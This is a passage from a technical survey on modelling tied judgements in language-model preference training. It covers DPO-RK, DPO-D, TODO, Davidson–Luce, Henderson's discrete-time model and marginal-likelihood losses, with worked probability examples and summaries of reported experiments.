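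### What discarding ties does to the scores

The usual practice is to drop tied pairs. If judges behave as Davidson's model describes, this loses information but introduces no bias. Among their clear verdicts on B and D, B wins 0.453/(0.453 + 0.227) = 2/3 of the time, which is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability, so ordinary DPO on the remaining pairs still targets the right scores.

Dropping ties can waste little information. Fisher information measures how much we can learn about an unknown quantity from data. For B and D, if $\nu$ is known, dropping the ties loses only about 4 percent of the Fisher information about the difference in scores. For weights of 10 and 1, it loses 31 percent, because a tie between such unequal responses is surprising and counts as evidence against a large gap. These figures assume many judgements of the same pair, but preference datasets often hold just one.

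If judges instead follow Rao and Kupper, B wins 0.5/0.7, or 71 percent, of the clear verdicts. A Bradley–Terry fit to those verdicts would put the odds at 2.5 instead of 2 and overstate the gap between the scores. To win, the weaker response has to overcome both the gap and the threshold, so the threshold turns a larger share of its wins into ties than of the stronger response's. The fit always keeps the two responses in the same order, but it multiplies the score difference by $2\nu/(\nu + 1)$ when they are nearly equal, which is 4/3 for $\nu = 2$, and adds almost $\log \nu$ to it when they are very unequal.

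In DPO, overstating every score difference by a third has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by 4/3. Developers choose $\beta$ by trial and error, so they may already correct for much of this bias without knowing it. Ties also contain information of their own, which is a stronger reason to keep them.

### DPO-RK and DPO-D

Chen and colleagues put DPO's scores into both models and called the results DPO-RK and DPO-D. Write $d = s_\theta(x,y_1) - s_\theta(x,y_2)$ for the difference between the scores. The training data marks each pair as either clear, with $y_1$ the winner, or tied. The losses are:

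| | Clear pair | Tied pair |
|---|---|---|
| DPO-RK | $-\log \sigma(d - \alpha)$ | $-\log \sigma(d - \alpha) - \log \sigma(-d - \alpha) - \log(\nu^2 - 1)$ |
| DPO-D | $-\log \dfrac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + \nu}$ | $-\log \dfrac{\nu}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + \nu}$ |

The clear-pair losses fall as $d$ grows, as in DPO, while the tied-pair losses are smallest when $d$ is zero. Under DPO-RK, a tie pushes $y_1$ by the probability that $y_2$ wins minus the probability that $y_1$ wins, and $y_2$ gets the opposite push. Under DPO-D, the push is half the same difference, computed with DPO-D's own winning probabilities. In both cases, the response that the model currently favors moves down and the other moves up, until neither is ahead.

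Suppose the policy gives B a weight of 3 and C a weight of 4/3, but the judge ranked them as tied. If responses of equal weight tie half the time, DPO-RK gives B a 0.43 probability of winning and C 0.13, so training on the tie pushes B down and C up by 0.30. DPO-D gives them probabilities of 0.36 and 0.16, and the tie pushes them in the same directions by 0.10. Ordinary DPO with B marked as the winner would push B up by 0.31, widening a gap that the judge did not find.

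Chen and colleagues set the constant $\nu$ by assuming that equally good responses tie half the time, which gives $\nu = 3$ for DPO-RK and $\nu = 2$ for DPO-D. (They write Davidson's constant as $2\nu$, so their value for DPO-D is 1.) They did not tune either value. Another developer could try several values, or estimate $\nu$ from data on how often judges declare ties.

### Why ties keep the policy near the reference

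DPO's score measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, so B and C have equal scores when training has multiplied both of their probabilities by the same factor. The probabilities themselves can still differ. If the reference policy was fifty times as likely to write B as C, a policy that satisfies the tie perfectly is still fifty times as likely to write B.

A formula for the ideal DPO policy makes this precise. If judges prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\gamma$, the average DPO loss on the pair is lowest when $\sigma(d) = \gamma$. Solving for the policy gives

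$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \left(\frac{\gamma}{1 - \gamma}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

For a tie, $\gamma$ is one half, so the last factor equals 1 and the ideal policy keeps the reference policy's ratio. Chen and colleagues use this to explain why ties strengthen regularization, the pull towards the reference policy. They derive the same formula for DPO-D, with the odds of winning to losing in place of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$.

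The explanation also covers ordinary DPO when the winner of a tied pair is arbitrary. Each such pair updates the model in a random direction, but on average the updates favor a score difference of zero. DPO-RK and DPO-D reach the same target without the noise. Their tied pairs have no effect at the start of training and begin to matter only once pairs with a clear winner have started to move the scores apart. A tie constrains the model only partly, because it fixes the ratio between the two responses' probabilities but lets both become more or less likely together.

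### Translation and summarization experiments

For translation, Chen and colleagues trained BLOOMZ-mt-7b, an open multilingual model. They sampled 32 translations of each source sentence and scored them with BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a human one. Each sentence gave one clear pair, made up of the best and worst translations, and one tied pair, made up of the two different translations with the closest scores. Half of the training pairs were therefore ties, all chosen by score rather than by human judgment. Ordinary DPO treated the slightly higher-scoring translation in each tied pair as the winner.

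For summarization, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR, a dataset in which people picked the better summary in every pair, leaving no ties. To create ties, the researchers first trained a model with DPO on all the data. For each prompt, they then relabeled the pair with the smallest score difference under that model as a tie, which changed about 14,000 pairs, or 15 percent. They used the reward model PairRM to compare the results with 256 human-written summaries.

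The table gives each method's best result over a range of $\beta$ values, and the KL divergence from the reference policy for that result. For translation, several settings shared the best score, so the table shows the smallest divergence among them. The last column compares the summarization models at similar, small divergences of about 6 to 8.

| Training | Chinese–English BLEURT | KL | Best summary win rate | KL | Win rate at small KL |
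|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs | 67.1 | 29.0 | 71.5 | 57.1 | 59.0 |
| DPO, clear and tied | 66.6 | 18.2 | 69.5 | 70.7 | 57.8 |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied | 67.1 | 11.7 | 68.0 | 12.5 | 65.6 |
| DPO-D, clear and tied | 67.1 | 13.3 | 71.5 | 54.1 | 64.8 |

Before preference training, the translation model scored 61.6 and the summarization model won 37.5 percent of comparisons. The table leaves out one DPO run at $\beta = 0.1$, whose model scored 67.7 by writing repetitive translations three times as long as they should be. That model scored well below the original translation model on COMET, a second automatic metric.

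Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO slightly lowered its best results. DPO-RK and DPO-D matched the best translation score of DPO trained on clear pairs while staying much closer to the reference model. In summarization, their advantage was clearest at small divergences, where both beat DPO by about 6 points. With 256 test summaries, a single win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, but both methods also beat DPO at most other small and moderate divergences.

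The results for French–English translation, which had only about 800 clear and tied pairs, do not support the same conclusion. DPO-RK and DPO-D reached a BLEURT score of 76.6, against 76.5 for DPO on clear pairs and 76.4 for DPO with ties. DPO with ties reached its best score at a divergence of 8.5, lower than the other methods at their best scores. BLEURT alone also overstates how well DPO-RK did here, because several DPO-RK models wrote translations 20 to 57 percent too long, and BLEU, which measures word overlap with a human translation, fell as low as 24, while DPO on clear pairs had reached 39.

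Some of the improvement could come from the threshold instead of the ties, because the threshold also changes the loss on clear pairs. At the start of training, DPO-RK pushes a clear winner up by 0.75, while DPO pushes it up by 0.5. Chen and colleagues note that DPO-RK on clear pairs is the same as an existing method, DPO with a fixed offset. The 2024 tables contain no runs of DPO-RK or DPO-D on clear pairs alone, which would separate the two effects.

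They also checked whether the summaries they had relabeled as ties were ties by swapping the winner and loser in each of those pairs and training with DPO again. The win rate changed from 58.6 to 60.9 percent, within the margin of error. This suggests that the human choices in these pairs contributed little that DPO could use, which supports treating the pairs as ties. It does not establish that the people who made the choices found the summaries equal.

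### What the models predict for new ties

A policy trained with DPO also predicts the outcome of new comparisons, because its scores imply a probability for each. Chen and colleagues tested these predictions on 3,980 clear and 3,980 tied pairs of translations held out from training, again using BLEURT to classify the pairs.

On most tied pairs, ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs gave one translation a probability near 1 of beating the other. At $\beta = 0.1$, the difference between the two scores averaged 0.7, but its standard deviation was 13.2. A difference of 13 implies odds of more than 400,000 to 1 that one translation beats the other. The standard deviation was 4.8 for DPO with ties in its training data, 2.0 for DPO-D, and 1.3 for DPO-RK.

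The researchers then classified each pair by its most probable outcome. With $\nu = 3$, the Rao–Kupper rule predicts a tie when the scores differ by less than about 0.85. These are the percentages it classified correctly at $\beta = 0.1$:

| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs | 87.1 | 33.1 | 60.1 |
| DPO, clear and tied | 72.0 | 62.1 | 67.0 |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied | 74.5 | 71.7 | 73.1 |

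Davidson's rule predicts a tie when the difference is at most about 1.39, and DPO-D reached 73.8 percent accuracy overall with this rule. Most of the improvement on ties came from including them in the training data, since even ordinary DPO nearly doubled its accuracy on ties when trained on them. The test is easier than real judgements would be, because its clear pairs are the best and worst of many samples and its ties are the closest two. It includes none of the moderately different pairs that are hardest to classify.

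### Ties with different meanings

The version that Chen and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025 added experiments with two other definitions of a tie. In one translation experiment, two responses tied when automatic metrics ranked them in opposite orders. Such responses are closer to incomparable than to equal, but the loss still pulls their scores together. The researchers report that both new methods beat DPO on every metric, with the best of five $\beta$ values chosen for each.

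The other experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. Before preference training, the model solved 70.9 percent of the test problems. The model answered each training problem eight times, and if all eight answers were correct, Chen and colleagues picked two at random as a tied pair. They report better performance than with DPO and attribute the improvement to the model continuing to solve problems it could already solve.

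That explanation fits the mathematics, because a tied pair trains the policy to keep the reference policy's ratio between two correct solutions. But ordinary preference training would skip a problem with eight correct answers, since it has no pair with a clear winner. Including ties therefore also added problems, all of which the model already solved reliably. Those problems could instead be used with an explicit penalty for moving away from the reference on them.

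### TODO

In *TODO* (Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization), Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) arrived at the same loss as DPO-RK. They model a judge with Rao and Kupper's threshold model, written in different notation, and their experiments cover general chat instead of translation and summarization.

TODO's threshold was chosen to keep the initial loss at or below 1.0 on a clear pair and 1.5 on a tied pair. When all scores are zero, these limits allow only thresholds between about 0.45 and 0.54, and the main experiments used $\alpha = 0.5$. Equal responses then tie with probability 0.24, about half the figure that Chen and colleagues assumed. Each wins with probability 0.38, so a tie is never the most probable outcome for any pair. TODO can still learn from ties with this threshold, but it can't detect them by picking the most probable outcome.

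With a larger threshold of $\alpha = 0.8$, training on UltraFeedback pairs without ties diverged, although DPO-RK trained successfully with a threshold of 1.1. The value of $\beta$ may explain the difference. Guo and colleagues set it to 0.01, so a score difference of 0.8 requires the policy to change the log ratio between two responses by 80.

The main training data came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had graded the responses on several qualities. Two responses tied if their weighted overall scores were equal, which happened in 17 percent of pairs. Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on sets of 20,000 pairs with 0, 10, 20 or 30 percent ties. DPO had to treat one response of each tied pair as the winner.

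On RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known winners, TODO beat DPO in all eight comparisons, by 0.9 to 3.3 points. The advantage came mostly from the benchmark's category of older preference datasets, one of five, where TODO led by 5 to 12 points. Averaged over the other four categories, TODO scored higher than DPO in four comparisons and lower in four. TODO also led when the training data had no ties, by 2.6 points for Mistral and 1.1 for Llama, so the threshold itself seems to account for some of the gain.

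Six multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning gave less consistent results. Mistral's average with DPO was 66.2 percent without ties, 70.6 with 10 percent ties and 65.6 with 30 percent. These swings suggest that scores varied more between training runs than between methods. TODO's average was higher than DPO's at every level of ties, but for Llama it was at most 0.1 point above the average before preference training (71.1).

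Guo and colleagues suggest that TODO benefits from learning the content of both tied responses. This is doubtful because the loss doesn't favor making both responses more likely. For a tie, its gradient pushes the two log-probabilities in opposite directions by equal amounts, and it is zero when the scores are equal. Better regularization is a simpler explanation for the benefit.

One of their experiments used ties that people had declared. Chen and colleagues had written in 2024 that no substantial preference dataset with such ties existed, but Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models, lets them vote for a tie. In a public dataset of these votes, 29.4 percent of the comparisons were ties. Guo and colleagues built a dataset called Chatarena from human votes in 96 languages, with 17 percent ties. They trained Mistral-7B on it and measured how often the model picked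 the winner in 1,500 test pairs. The table shows the percentages, with the same test for UltraFeedback:

| Training | UltraFeedback, no ties | UltraFeedback, 20% ties | Chatarena, no ties | Chatarena, 17% ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.4 | 75.0 | 77.5 | 76.3 |
| SimPO | 77.8 | 76.4 | 76.3 | 76.3 |
| TODO, α = 0.1 | 77.2 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 78.5 |
| TODO, α = 0.2 | 77.7 | 76.4 | 77.0 | 77.9 |
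| TODO, α = 0.5 | 77.3 | 76.9 | 77.5 | 77.9 |

At all three thresholds, replacing clear pairs with ties made TODO slightly worse on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4's scores defined the ties, and slightly better on Chatarena, where people labeled them. The improvement on Chatarena shrank from 1.7 points to 0.3 as the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.5. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the pattern could be chance. In the comparison most relevant to a developer deciding whether to keep human ties, TODO with ties led DPO without them by 0.4 to 1.0 points, which is also too small to settle the question.

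## How is a probability assigned to a ranking that contains ties?

The two-response models give a tie its own probability, but a judge who ranks four responses may tie two, three or all of them. Plackett–Luce can cover these rankings if the judge may pick either a single response or a group of tied responses at each step. For the ranking with A first, B and C tied, and D last, the judge picks A from the four responses, then B and C together from the remaining three, and finally D. To give this ranking a probability, a model must assign a probability to every choice the judge could have made at each step.

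### The Davidson–Luce model

Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, extended Davidson's model for pairs to any number of items. A group $T$ of $t$ responses gets a weight of its own, the geometric mean of its members' weights times a tie parameter for groups of that size:

$$f(T) = \delta_t \left(\prod_{i \in T} w_i\right)^{1/t}, \qquad \delta_1 = 1.$$

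The probability of picking $T$ is $f(T)$ divided by the sum of $f$ over all available groups. With three responses left, there are seven groups: three single responses, three pairs, and all three together. The parameter $\delta_2$ controls how common two-way ties are, $\delta_3$ does the same for three-way ties, and so on. If all the $\delta$ parameters are zero, the model reduces to Plackett–Luce.

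Take the usual weights of 4, 2, 2 and 1, allow ties of two responses only, and set $\delta_2 = 0.5$. Two equally good responses then tie 20 percent of the time in a direct comparison. At the first step, the four single responses have a total weight of 9. The geometric means of the six pairs add up to 12.49, which the tie parameter halves to 6.24. The judge therefore picks A alone with probability 4/15.24, or 0.262. At the second step, the single responses B, C and D contribute 5 and the three pairs 2.41. The pair B and C has weight 0.5 × 2 = 1, so its probability is 1/7.41, or 0.135. D is then the only response left, and the whole ranking has probability

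$$0.262 \times 0.135 \times 1 \approx 0.035.$$

This is small because the model spreads its probability over 66 possible rankings. The strict orders A, B, C, D and A, C, B, D each get 0.038.

If B's weight rises to 3 and C's falls to 4/3, their geometric mean is still 2, but the probability of the tied ranking drops to 0.033 because the judge becomes more likely to pick B alone. Under Plackett–Luce with the tie broken in B's favor, the same change raises the ranking's probability.

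In *Modelling rankings in R*, Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2019) implemented the model in PlackettLuce, a package for the statistics language R. The package estimates the tie parameters together with the weights. They tried it on 745 taste comparisons of six chocolate puddings, which Davidson had analyzed in 1970. The estimate of $\delta_2$ was about 0.75, so two equally liked puddings would tie 27 percent of the time.

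Davidson–Luce keeps Luce's axiom for single winners, whose probabilities remain proportional to their weights. But it loses a property of Plackett–Luce, under which one response has the same chance of beating another whether the judge sees only those two or a longer list. In the example, B and C tie 20 percent of the time when the judge sees only those two, but 13 percent of the time when A and D are also in the list. Ties for first place become more common as the list grows, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of single responses. With $\delta_2 = 0.5$, four equally good responses produce a tie for first place 43 percent of the time, and nine produce one 67 percent of the time. A developer whose rankings vary in length, as InstructGPT's did, might need different tie parameters for each length.

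### The number of possible groups

A step with $m$ responses left has $2^m - 1$ possible groups, which is 15 for four responses, 511 for nine, and more than a million for twenty. With ten responses left, limiting ties to at most four responses reduces the number of possible groups from 1,023 to 385.

Turner and colleagues expect their software to work well with ties of up to four items if the numbers of items and distinct rankings are moderate. In a test with 5,000 rankings of ten items each, drawn from a pool of 100 items, fitting the model took 18 seconds and estimating its uncertainty took another 15. They consider the software suitable for sport, where ties of more than three competitors are extremely rare. For data with larger ties, they suggest methods that do not treat a tie as an outcome.

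Automatic checkers often produce larger ties, such as five wrong answers out of eight. But eight responses can form only 255 groups, and adding 255 numbers takes very little time compared with running a language model on eight texts. With 64 responses, there would be about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ groups, which is too many to list.

Even then, the sum can be computed without listing every group. The geometric mean of a group of size $k$ is the product of the $k$th roots of its members' weights. The sum of these products over all groups of size $k$ is an elementary symmetric polynomial, which a short recursion computes by including one response at a time. For 64 responses and ties of every size, this takes about 130,000 multiplications and additions.

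### Models over ordered partitions

*Probabilistic Models over Ordered Partitions with Application in Learning to Rank* (Tran, Phung and Venkatesh, 2018, though the work goes back to about 2010) describes a similar model from research on search engines. It also builds a ranking by choosing one group after another. The same researchers judged it intractable to model whole rankings of survey categories, but here they avoid counting all the rankings because each step involves only the groups still available.

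They tried two ways of weighting a group. One, the geometric mean, gives the Davidson–Luce model with every tie parameter equal to 1. They estimated the gradient by sampling instead of summing over all groups. The algorithm starts from the group in the data, changes the group's members at random for a few steps, and compares the result with the original. This estimate is fast to compute but slightly biased.

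The other is the arithmetic mean, which makes the sum easy. Every response belongs to the same number of groups of each size, so the total is just the sum of the individual weights times $(2^m - 1)/m$. Apart from a constant that does not affect training, the loss for picking group $T$ from the remaining responses $R$ is

$$-\log \frac{\sum_{i \in T} w_i}{\sum_{i \in R} w_i}.$$

This shortcut removes most of the meaning of a tie, because with the arithmetic mean the size of the chosen group does not depend on the weights. Two responses tie one third of the time whether their weights are 1 and 1 or 100 and 1, so a tie is no evidence that they are close. In the example, the loss depends on B and C only through the sum of their weights, so it is the same for weights of 2 and 2 as for 3.9 and 0.1.

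Tran and colleagues tested their models on data from Yahoo's learning-to-rank challenge, with 473,134 documents returned for 19,944 queries. Each document had a relevance grade from 0 to 4, so ties were common. They trained the models to score documents using 90 percent of the queries, then had them rank the documents for the rest. The table shows expected reciprocal rank, a measure that rewards placing relevant documents near the top. The last column gives results for a larger set of features, built from products of the original ones.

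| Method | Original features | Product features |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, tied pairs dropped | 0.4919 | 0.5049 |
| Plackett–Luce, ties broken by the sorting software | 0.4955 | 0.5030 |
| Rao–Kupper pairs | 0.4946 | 0.5030 |
| Davidson pairs | 0.4941 | 0.5013 |
| Groups, arithmetic mean | 0.5038 | 0.5086 |
| Groups, geometric mean, Gibbs sampling | 0.5037 | 0.5040 |
| Groups, geometric mean, Metropolis–Hastings sampling | 0.5045 | 0.5053 |

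With the original features, all three group models beat Plackett–Luce by 1.7 to 1.8 percent. Tran and colleagues call this significant because the top 20 entries in the challenge were only 1.56 percent apart. With the product features, only the arithmetic mean clearly beat the alternatives, although Tran and colleagues write that all their models did. The two geometric versions scored below Bradley–Terry (0.671 against 0.684) on a second measure, which covers the top five documents. This may be due to the sampling and a cruder training procedure rather than the model itself. The results come from a single split of the data and have no error estimates.

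The arithmetic mean, which treats a tie as no evidence of similarity, was the most consistent winner. The two pairwise models that do pull tied documents together beat Bradley–Terry slightly with the original features but lost to it with the product features. The improvement therefore seems to come from modelling the levels jointly without imposing an order within them, rather than from learning that tied documents are equal. With only five grades, documents in the same grade could differ considerably in relevance.

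### A race with a coarse stopwatch

Under Plackett–Luce, ties are impossible because no two alarm clocks ring at the same instant. *Modelling and analysis of rank ordered data with ties* (Henderson, 2022) allows ties by replacing the continuous ringing times with whole numbers. Each response has its own biased coin, which is tossed once per round until it lands heads. Responses are ranked by the round in which this happens, and those with the same round tie.

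The same model results from timing the alarm clocks with a stopwatch that only counts intervals of length $\tau$. A response's chance of heads is then the chance that its clock rings within one interval, $\theta_i = 1 - e^{-w_i \tau}$. The probability that group $T$ is the next to finish from the remaining responses $R$ is

$$\frac{\prod_{i \in T} \theta_i \prod_{i \in R \setminus T} (1 - \theta_i)}{1 - \prod_{i \in R} (1 - \theta_i)}.$$

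The numerator is the probability that the members of $T$ get heads and all the others get tails. The denominator is the probability that at least one competitor gets heads, since a round without heads doesn't give anyone a place. In the example, with 12-second stopwatch intervals, A finishes first alone with probability 0.243, and B and C then tie for second with probability 0.141. The product, 0.034, is the probability of the whole ranking and is close to the Davidson–Luce result. As the intervals shrink, ties disappear and the model approaches Plackett–Luce.

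The formula contains no sum over groups, so it works for much longer lists. Henderson applied the model to ten rankings of 32 items, where the first step alone has more than four billion possible groups, and to 46 golf results involving 631 players. Adding other responses to the list doesn't change how often two particular responses tie. With the 12-second stopwatch, B and C tie 20 percent of the time whether or not A and D take part.

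The model has no separate parameter for ties, so the weights determine both which items win and how often ties occur. With the same stopwatch, two responses as good as A tie 38 percent of the time, and two as weak as D tie 10 percent of the time. This would suit a judge who finds excellent responses hard to tell apart, but programs that fail every test tie at the bottom. Henderson also describes a reverse version, in which the last to finish is the best, so ties are more common among weak items. On the pudding data, the two versions fit about equally well and agreed on the best brand, but the brands in second and fifth place swapped positions.

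### Training a policy on tied groups

Searches of research preprints found no language model trained with tied groups as outcomes. The closest work is DPO-D, in which Chen and colleagues used Davidson's model for pairs. Haldar and colleagues name ties as a challenge in training on rankings and cite Henderson, but their loss does not account for ties. Tang and Feng trained only on single responses or lists without ties. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) sums over the possible orders of responses whose positions are unspecified, so it treats their order as unknown instead of treating the tie as an outcome.

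Davidson–Luce has been used to compare finished models. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) included it among 72 methods for ranking 20 language models by their answers to Olympiad-style math problems. On each attempt at a problem, the models that solved it tied for first and the rest tied for last. With 80 attempts per problem, most of the 72 methods produced nearly the same ranking as average accuracy did, so the treatment of ties mattered little there.

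Davidson–Luce could also train a policy. The loss below is a derivation from the published formulas, and nobody appears to have tested it. DPO requires the unknown constant $Z(x)$ to cancel, and $Z(x)$ multiplies the weights of all responses to a prompt by the same factor $c$. The geometric mean of any group then grows by that factor too:

$$\left(\prod_{i \in T} c\,w_i\right)^{1/t} = c \left(\prod_{i \in T} w_i\right)^{1/t}.$$

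At each step, $c$ therefore multiplies both the chosen group's weight and the sum over all groups, so it cancels. If a group's weight were the plain product of its members' weights, $c$ would not cancel, because a pair's weight would be multiplied by $c^2$ and a single response's weight only by $c$.

It also fails for Henderson's model, where the probabilities depend on the overall scale of the weights. If all four weights in the example double, B and C tie 38 percent of the time instead of 20. A developer could still put the policy's scores into Henderson's formula with a fixed interval, but that would mean guessing $Z(x)$ for every prompt.

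For a ranking made up of groups $C_1, \dots, C_J$, let $R_j$ be the responses still available at step $j$, and let $\bar{s}_\theta(S)$ be the average of the policy's scores over a group $S$. The Davidson–Luce loss is

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{J} \left[ \log \delta_{|C_j|} + \bar{s}_\theta(C_j) - \log \sum_{S \subseteq R_j,\, S \neq \emptyset} \delta_{|S|}\, e^{\bar{s}_\theta(S)} \right].$$

Each step awards one win, which the members of the chosen group share equally. The gradient for a response is the share it received minus its expected share under the model, summed over the steps. Firth and colleagues describe the same way of sharing wins for tournaments. When every set of three players meets equally often, the fitted weights rank the players in the same order as a points table that awards 6 points for an outright win, 3 each for a two-way tie and 2 each for a three-way tie.

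With the example's weights and $\delta_2 = 0.5$, training pushes A up by 0.61, B and C down by 0.12 each, and D down by 0.38. Plackett–Luce training with a broken tie would separate B from C, but here they get the same push. If the policy instead gives B a weight of 3 and C a weight of 4/3, B's push becomes −0.31 and C's +0.05, which moves their weights closer together. The loss can also use a prompt whose responses are all tied, provided that the tie parameter for a group of that size is above zero. As with tied pairs under DPO-D, such a prompt affects training only once the responses' scores differ.

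The developer would still have to choose the tie parameters. In a list of four equally good responses, Chen and colleagues' value of $\delta_2 = 2$ would produce a tie for first place 75 percent of the time, even if larger ties were not allowed. It would be safer to learn the parameters along with the policy, raising $\delta_t$ when the data contains more ties of size $t$ than the model predicts and lowering it when there are fewer.

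## How can training leave the order of tied responses open?

A developer can treat the order of tied responses as unknown, instead of giving the tie a probability of its own. The loss then uses the total probability of all compatible rankings, the strict rankings that respect every comparison the judge made. This total is the marginal likelihood:

$$P(\mathcal{R}) = \sum_{\sigma \text{ compatible with } \mathcal{R}} P(\sigma),$$

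where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of comparisons and $P(\sigma)$ is the Plackett–Luce probability of a strict ranking. In the running example, two rankings are compatible: A, B, C, D and A, C, B, D. With weights 4, 2, 2 and 1, each has probability 16/135, so the marginal likelihood is 32/135, or about 0.237.

The race between alarm clocks gives the same answer without a list of rankings. The judge's comparisons all hold if A's clock rings first and D's rings last. A's clock rings first with probability 4/9. Among the other three, D's clock rings before B's with probability 1/3, before C's with probability 1/3, and before both with probability 1/5. D's clock therefore rings last with probability 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 + 1/5 = 8/15, where the 1/5 is added back because the case in which D's clock rings before both was subtracted twice. The probability that all the comparisons hold is 4/9 × 8/15 = 32/135.

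The product of the five separate pair probabilities was 0.158. The joint probability is higher because the comparisons tend to be true together. For example, if A's clock rings early, A beats all of B, C and D.

Several earlier losses are special cases of the marginal likelihood. If the judge compared only two responses, the marginal likelihood is their Bradley–Terry probability, however many other responses are in the list. If the judge only picked one best response, the marginal likelihood is the first Plackett–Luce factor. DPO's scores can be used in the formula unchanged because the unknown constant $Z(x)$ cancels in the probability of every compatible ranking.

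The idea is older than its use on language models. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* credits it to *Learning Plackett-Luce Mixtures from Partial Preferences*, a 2019 paper by Ao Liu, Zhibing Zhao and colleagues. *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data* (Jiang and Nicholls, 2024) also cites that paper for learning the Plackett–Luce model from partial orders.

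### The push on tied responses

The gradient of the log marginal likelihood is an average. Each compatible ranking would push the responses up and down in the usual Plackett–Luce way, and the marginal likelihood averages these pushes:

$$\beta \sum_i \Big[ \sum_{\sigma} \omega(\sigma)\, c_i(\sigma) \Big] \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x), \qquad \omega(\sigma) = \frac{P(\sigma)}{P(\mathcal{R})}.$$

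$c_i(\sigma)$ is the push that response $i$ would get if $\sigma$ were the recorded ranking, and $\omega(\sigma)$ is the probability of $\sigma$ given that the comparisons hold. In the example, the two rankings are equally likely, so A gets +0.56, B and C get +0.04 each, and D gets −0.64. Breaking the tie by coin flip would give the same pushes on average, but here every training step uses these averages, so the policy has no accidental order to memorize.

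Unlike Davidson–Luce, this loss doesn't reward equal scores. If the judge ties every response to a prompt, every ranking is compatible with the judgment, so the marginal likelihood is 1 whatever the scores, and the prompt has no effect on training. The developer also doesn't need to choose tie parameters.

Training can still move tied responses closer together indirectly, because both must rank above and below the same responses. Suppose the policy gives B a weight of 3 and C a weight of 4/3. The marginal likelihood falls from 0.237 to 0.218, and training pushes B down by 0.16 and C up by 0.25. It raises C because C is more likely than B to fall below D. This effect nearly disappears when the weights of A and D are far from those of B and C. If A has weight 400 and D has weight 0.01, the pushes on B and C are both smaller than 0.01, although B's weight is still more than twice C's. Davidson–Luce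 with $\delta_2 = 0.5$ would still push B down by 0.17 and C up by 0.14.

The marginal likelihood suits a tie that leaves the order unknown, but it discards information if the judge found B and C equally good. With only two responses, using it is the same as dropping ties, so it has the same bias if judges follow Rao and Kupper's model.

The method also covers responses that nobody can compare. In the earlier example of a problem with four tests, program B beat program E, and program C was comparable with neither. Three strict rankings fit these results, with C first, in the middle or last. Their probabilities add up to $w_B/(w_B + w_E)$, because C's weight cancels. Jiang and Nicholls warn against treating every missing comparison as uncertainty about a true order, since sometimes no such order exists. The distinction matters less for training, because the loss never favors one order of B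 and C over the other.

### Computing the sum

Listing every compatible ranking quickly becomes impractical as more responses tie. If 15 responses tie above a single lower one, there are 15!, or about 1.3 trillion, compatible rankings. But many of these rankings have the same set of responses left to rank at some point, so a program can handle them together.

Let $H(R)$ be the probability of finishing the ranking correctly when the responses in $R$ remain. A response can come next only if no remaining response has to come before it. Then

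$$H(R) = \sum_{i \text{ can come next}} \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \in R} w_j}\, H(R \setminus \{i\}), \qquad H(\emptyset) = 1.$$

In the example, $H(\{C, D\})$ and $H(\{B, D\})$ are both 2/3. So $H(\{B, C, D\})$ is 2/5 × 2/3 + 2/5 × 2/3 = 8/15, and multiplying by 4/9 gives the full probability. The denominator must include every remaining response, even those that cannot come next. Otherwise A would come first with probability 1, and training would not raise its score.

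With $N$ responses there are at most $2^N$ sets to evaluate, which is 256 for eight responses and 65,536 for sixteen. The computation still grows exponentially in the worst case, and probably no fast method works for every partial order. If all weights are equal, each of the $N!$ strict rankings has the same probability, so the marginal likelihood is the number of compatible rankings divided by $N!$. Counting compatible rankings is #P-complete, so it is at least as hard as every problem in a large class of counting problems, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for it. Li, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking*, put the practical limit at about 40 items. According to *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (2020), this difficulty limited most earlier work to special cases such as pairs and top-$k$ lists.

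The marginal likelihood is easier to compute for rankings with ties, because their groups form layers. It is a product with one factor per group. Each factor is the probability that every clock in the group rings before any clock in the groups below, so the last group's factor is always 1. For the eight programs from APPS with groups of two, three and three, the recursion visits 18 sets instead of 256.

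Each factor is also a one-dimensional integral. The first clock to ring among the lower groups behaves like a single clock whose rate is their total weight $L$. Averaging over the time at which it rings gives, for a tied group $T$,

$$\int_0^1 \prod_{i \in T} \left(1 - u^{\,w_i / L}\right) du.$$

For B and C above D, this is the integral of $(1 - u^2)^2$, which is 8/15. A computer can approximate the integral for groups much too large for the recursion. *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference* (Ma, Yi and colleagues, 2020) uses numerical integration for both the likelihood and its gradient. For $N$ items, where the largest group other than the lowest-ranked one has $S$ members, computation time grows as $N + S^3$, compared with $N + S!$ for direct summation. The paper reports better results than standard ranking methods on tasks where each example can have many correct labels out of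 a very large set.

### Tied times in survival analysis

Medical statisticians met the same problem earlier. In the Cox model, which Nagpal connects to Plackett–Luce, each death contributes a factor to the likelihood, equal to the patient's hazard divided by the total hazard of everyone still at risk. If a study records only the day of each death, the order of deaths on the same day is unknown.

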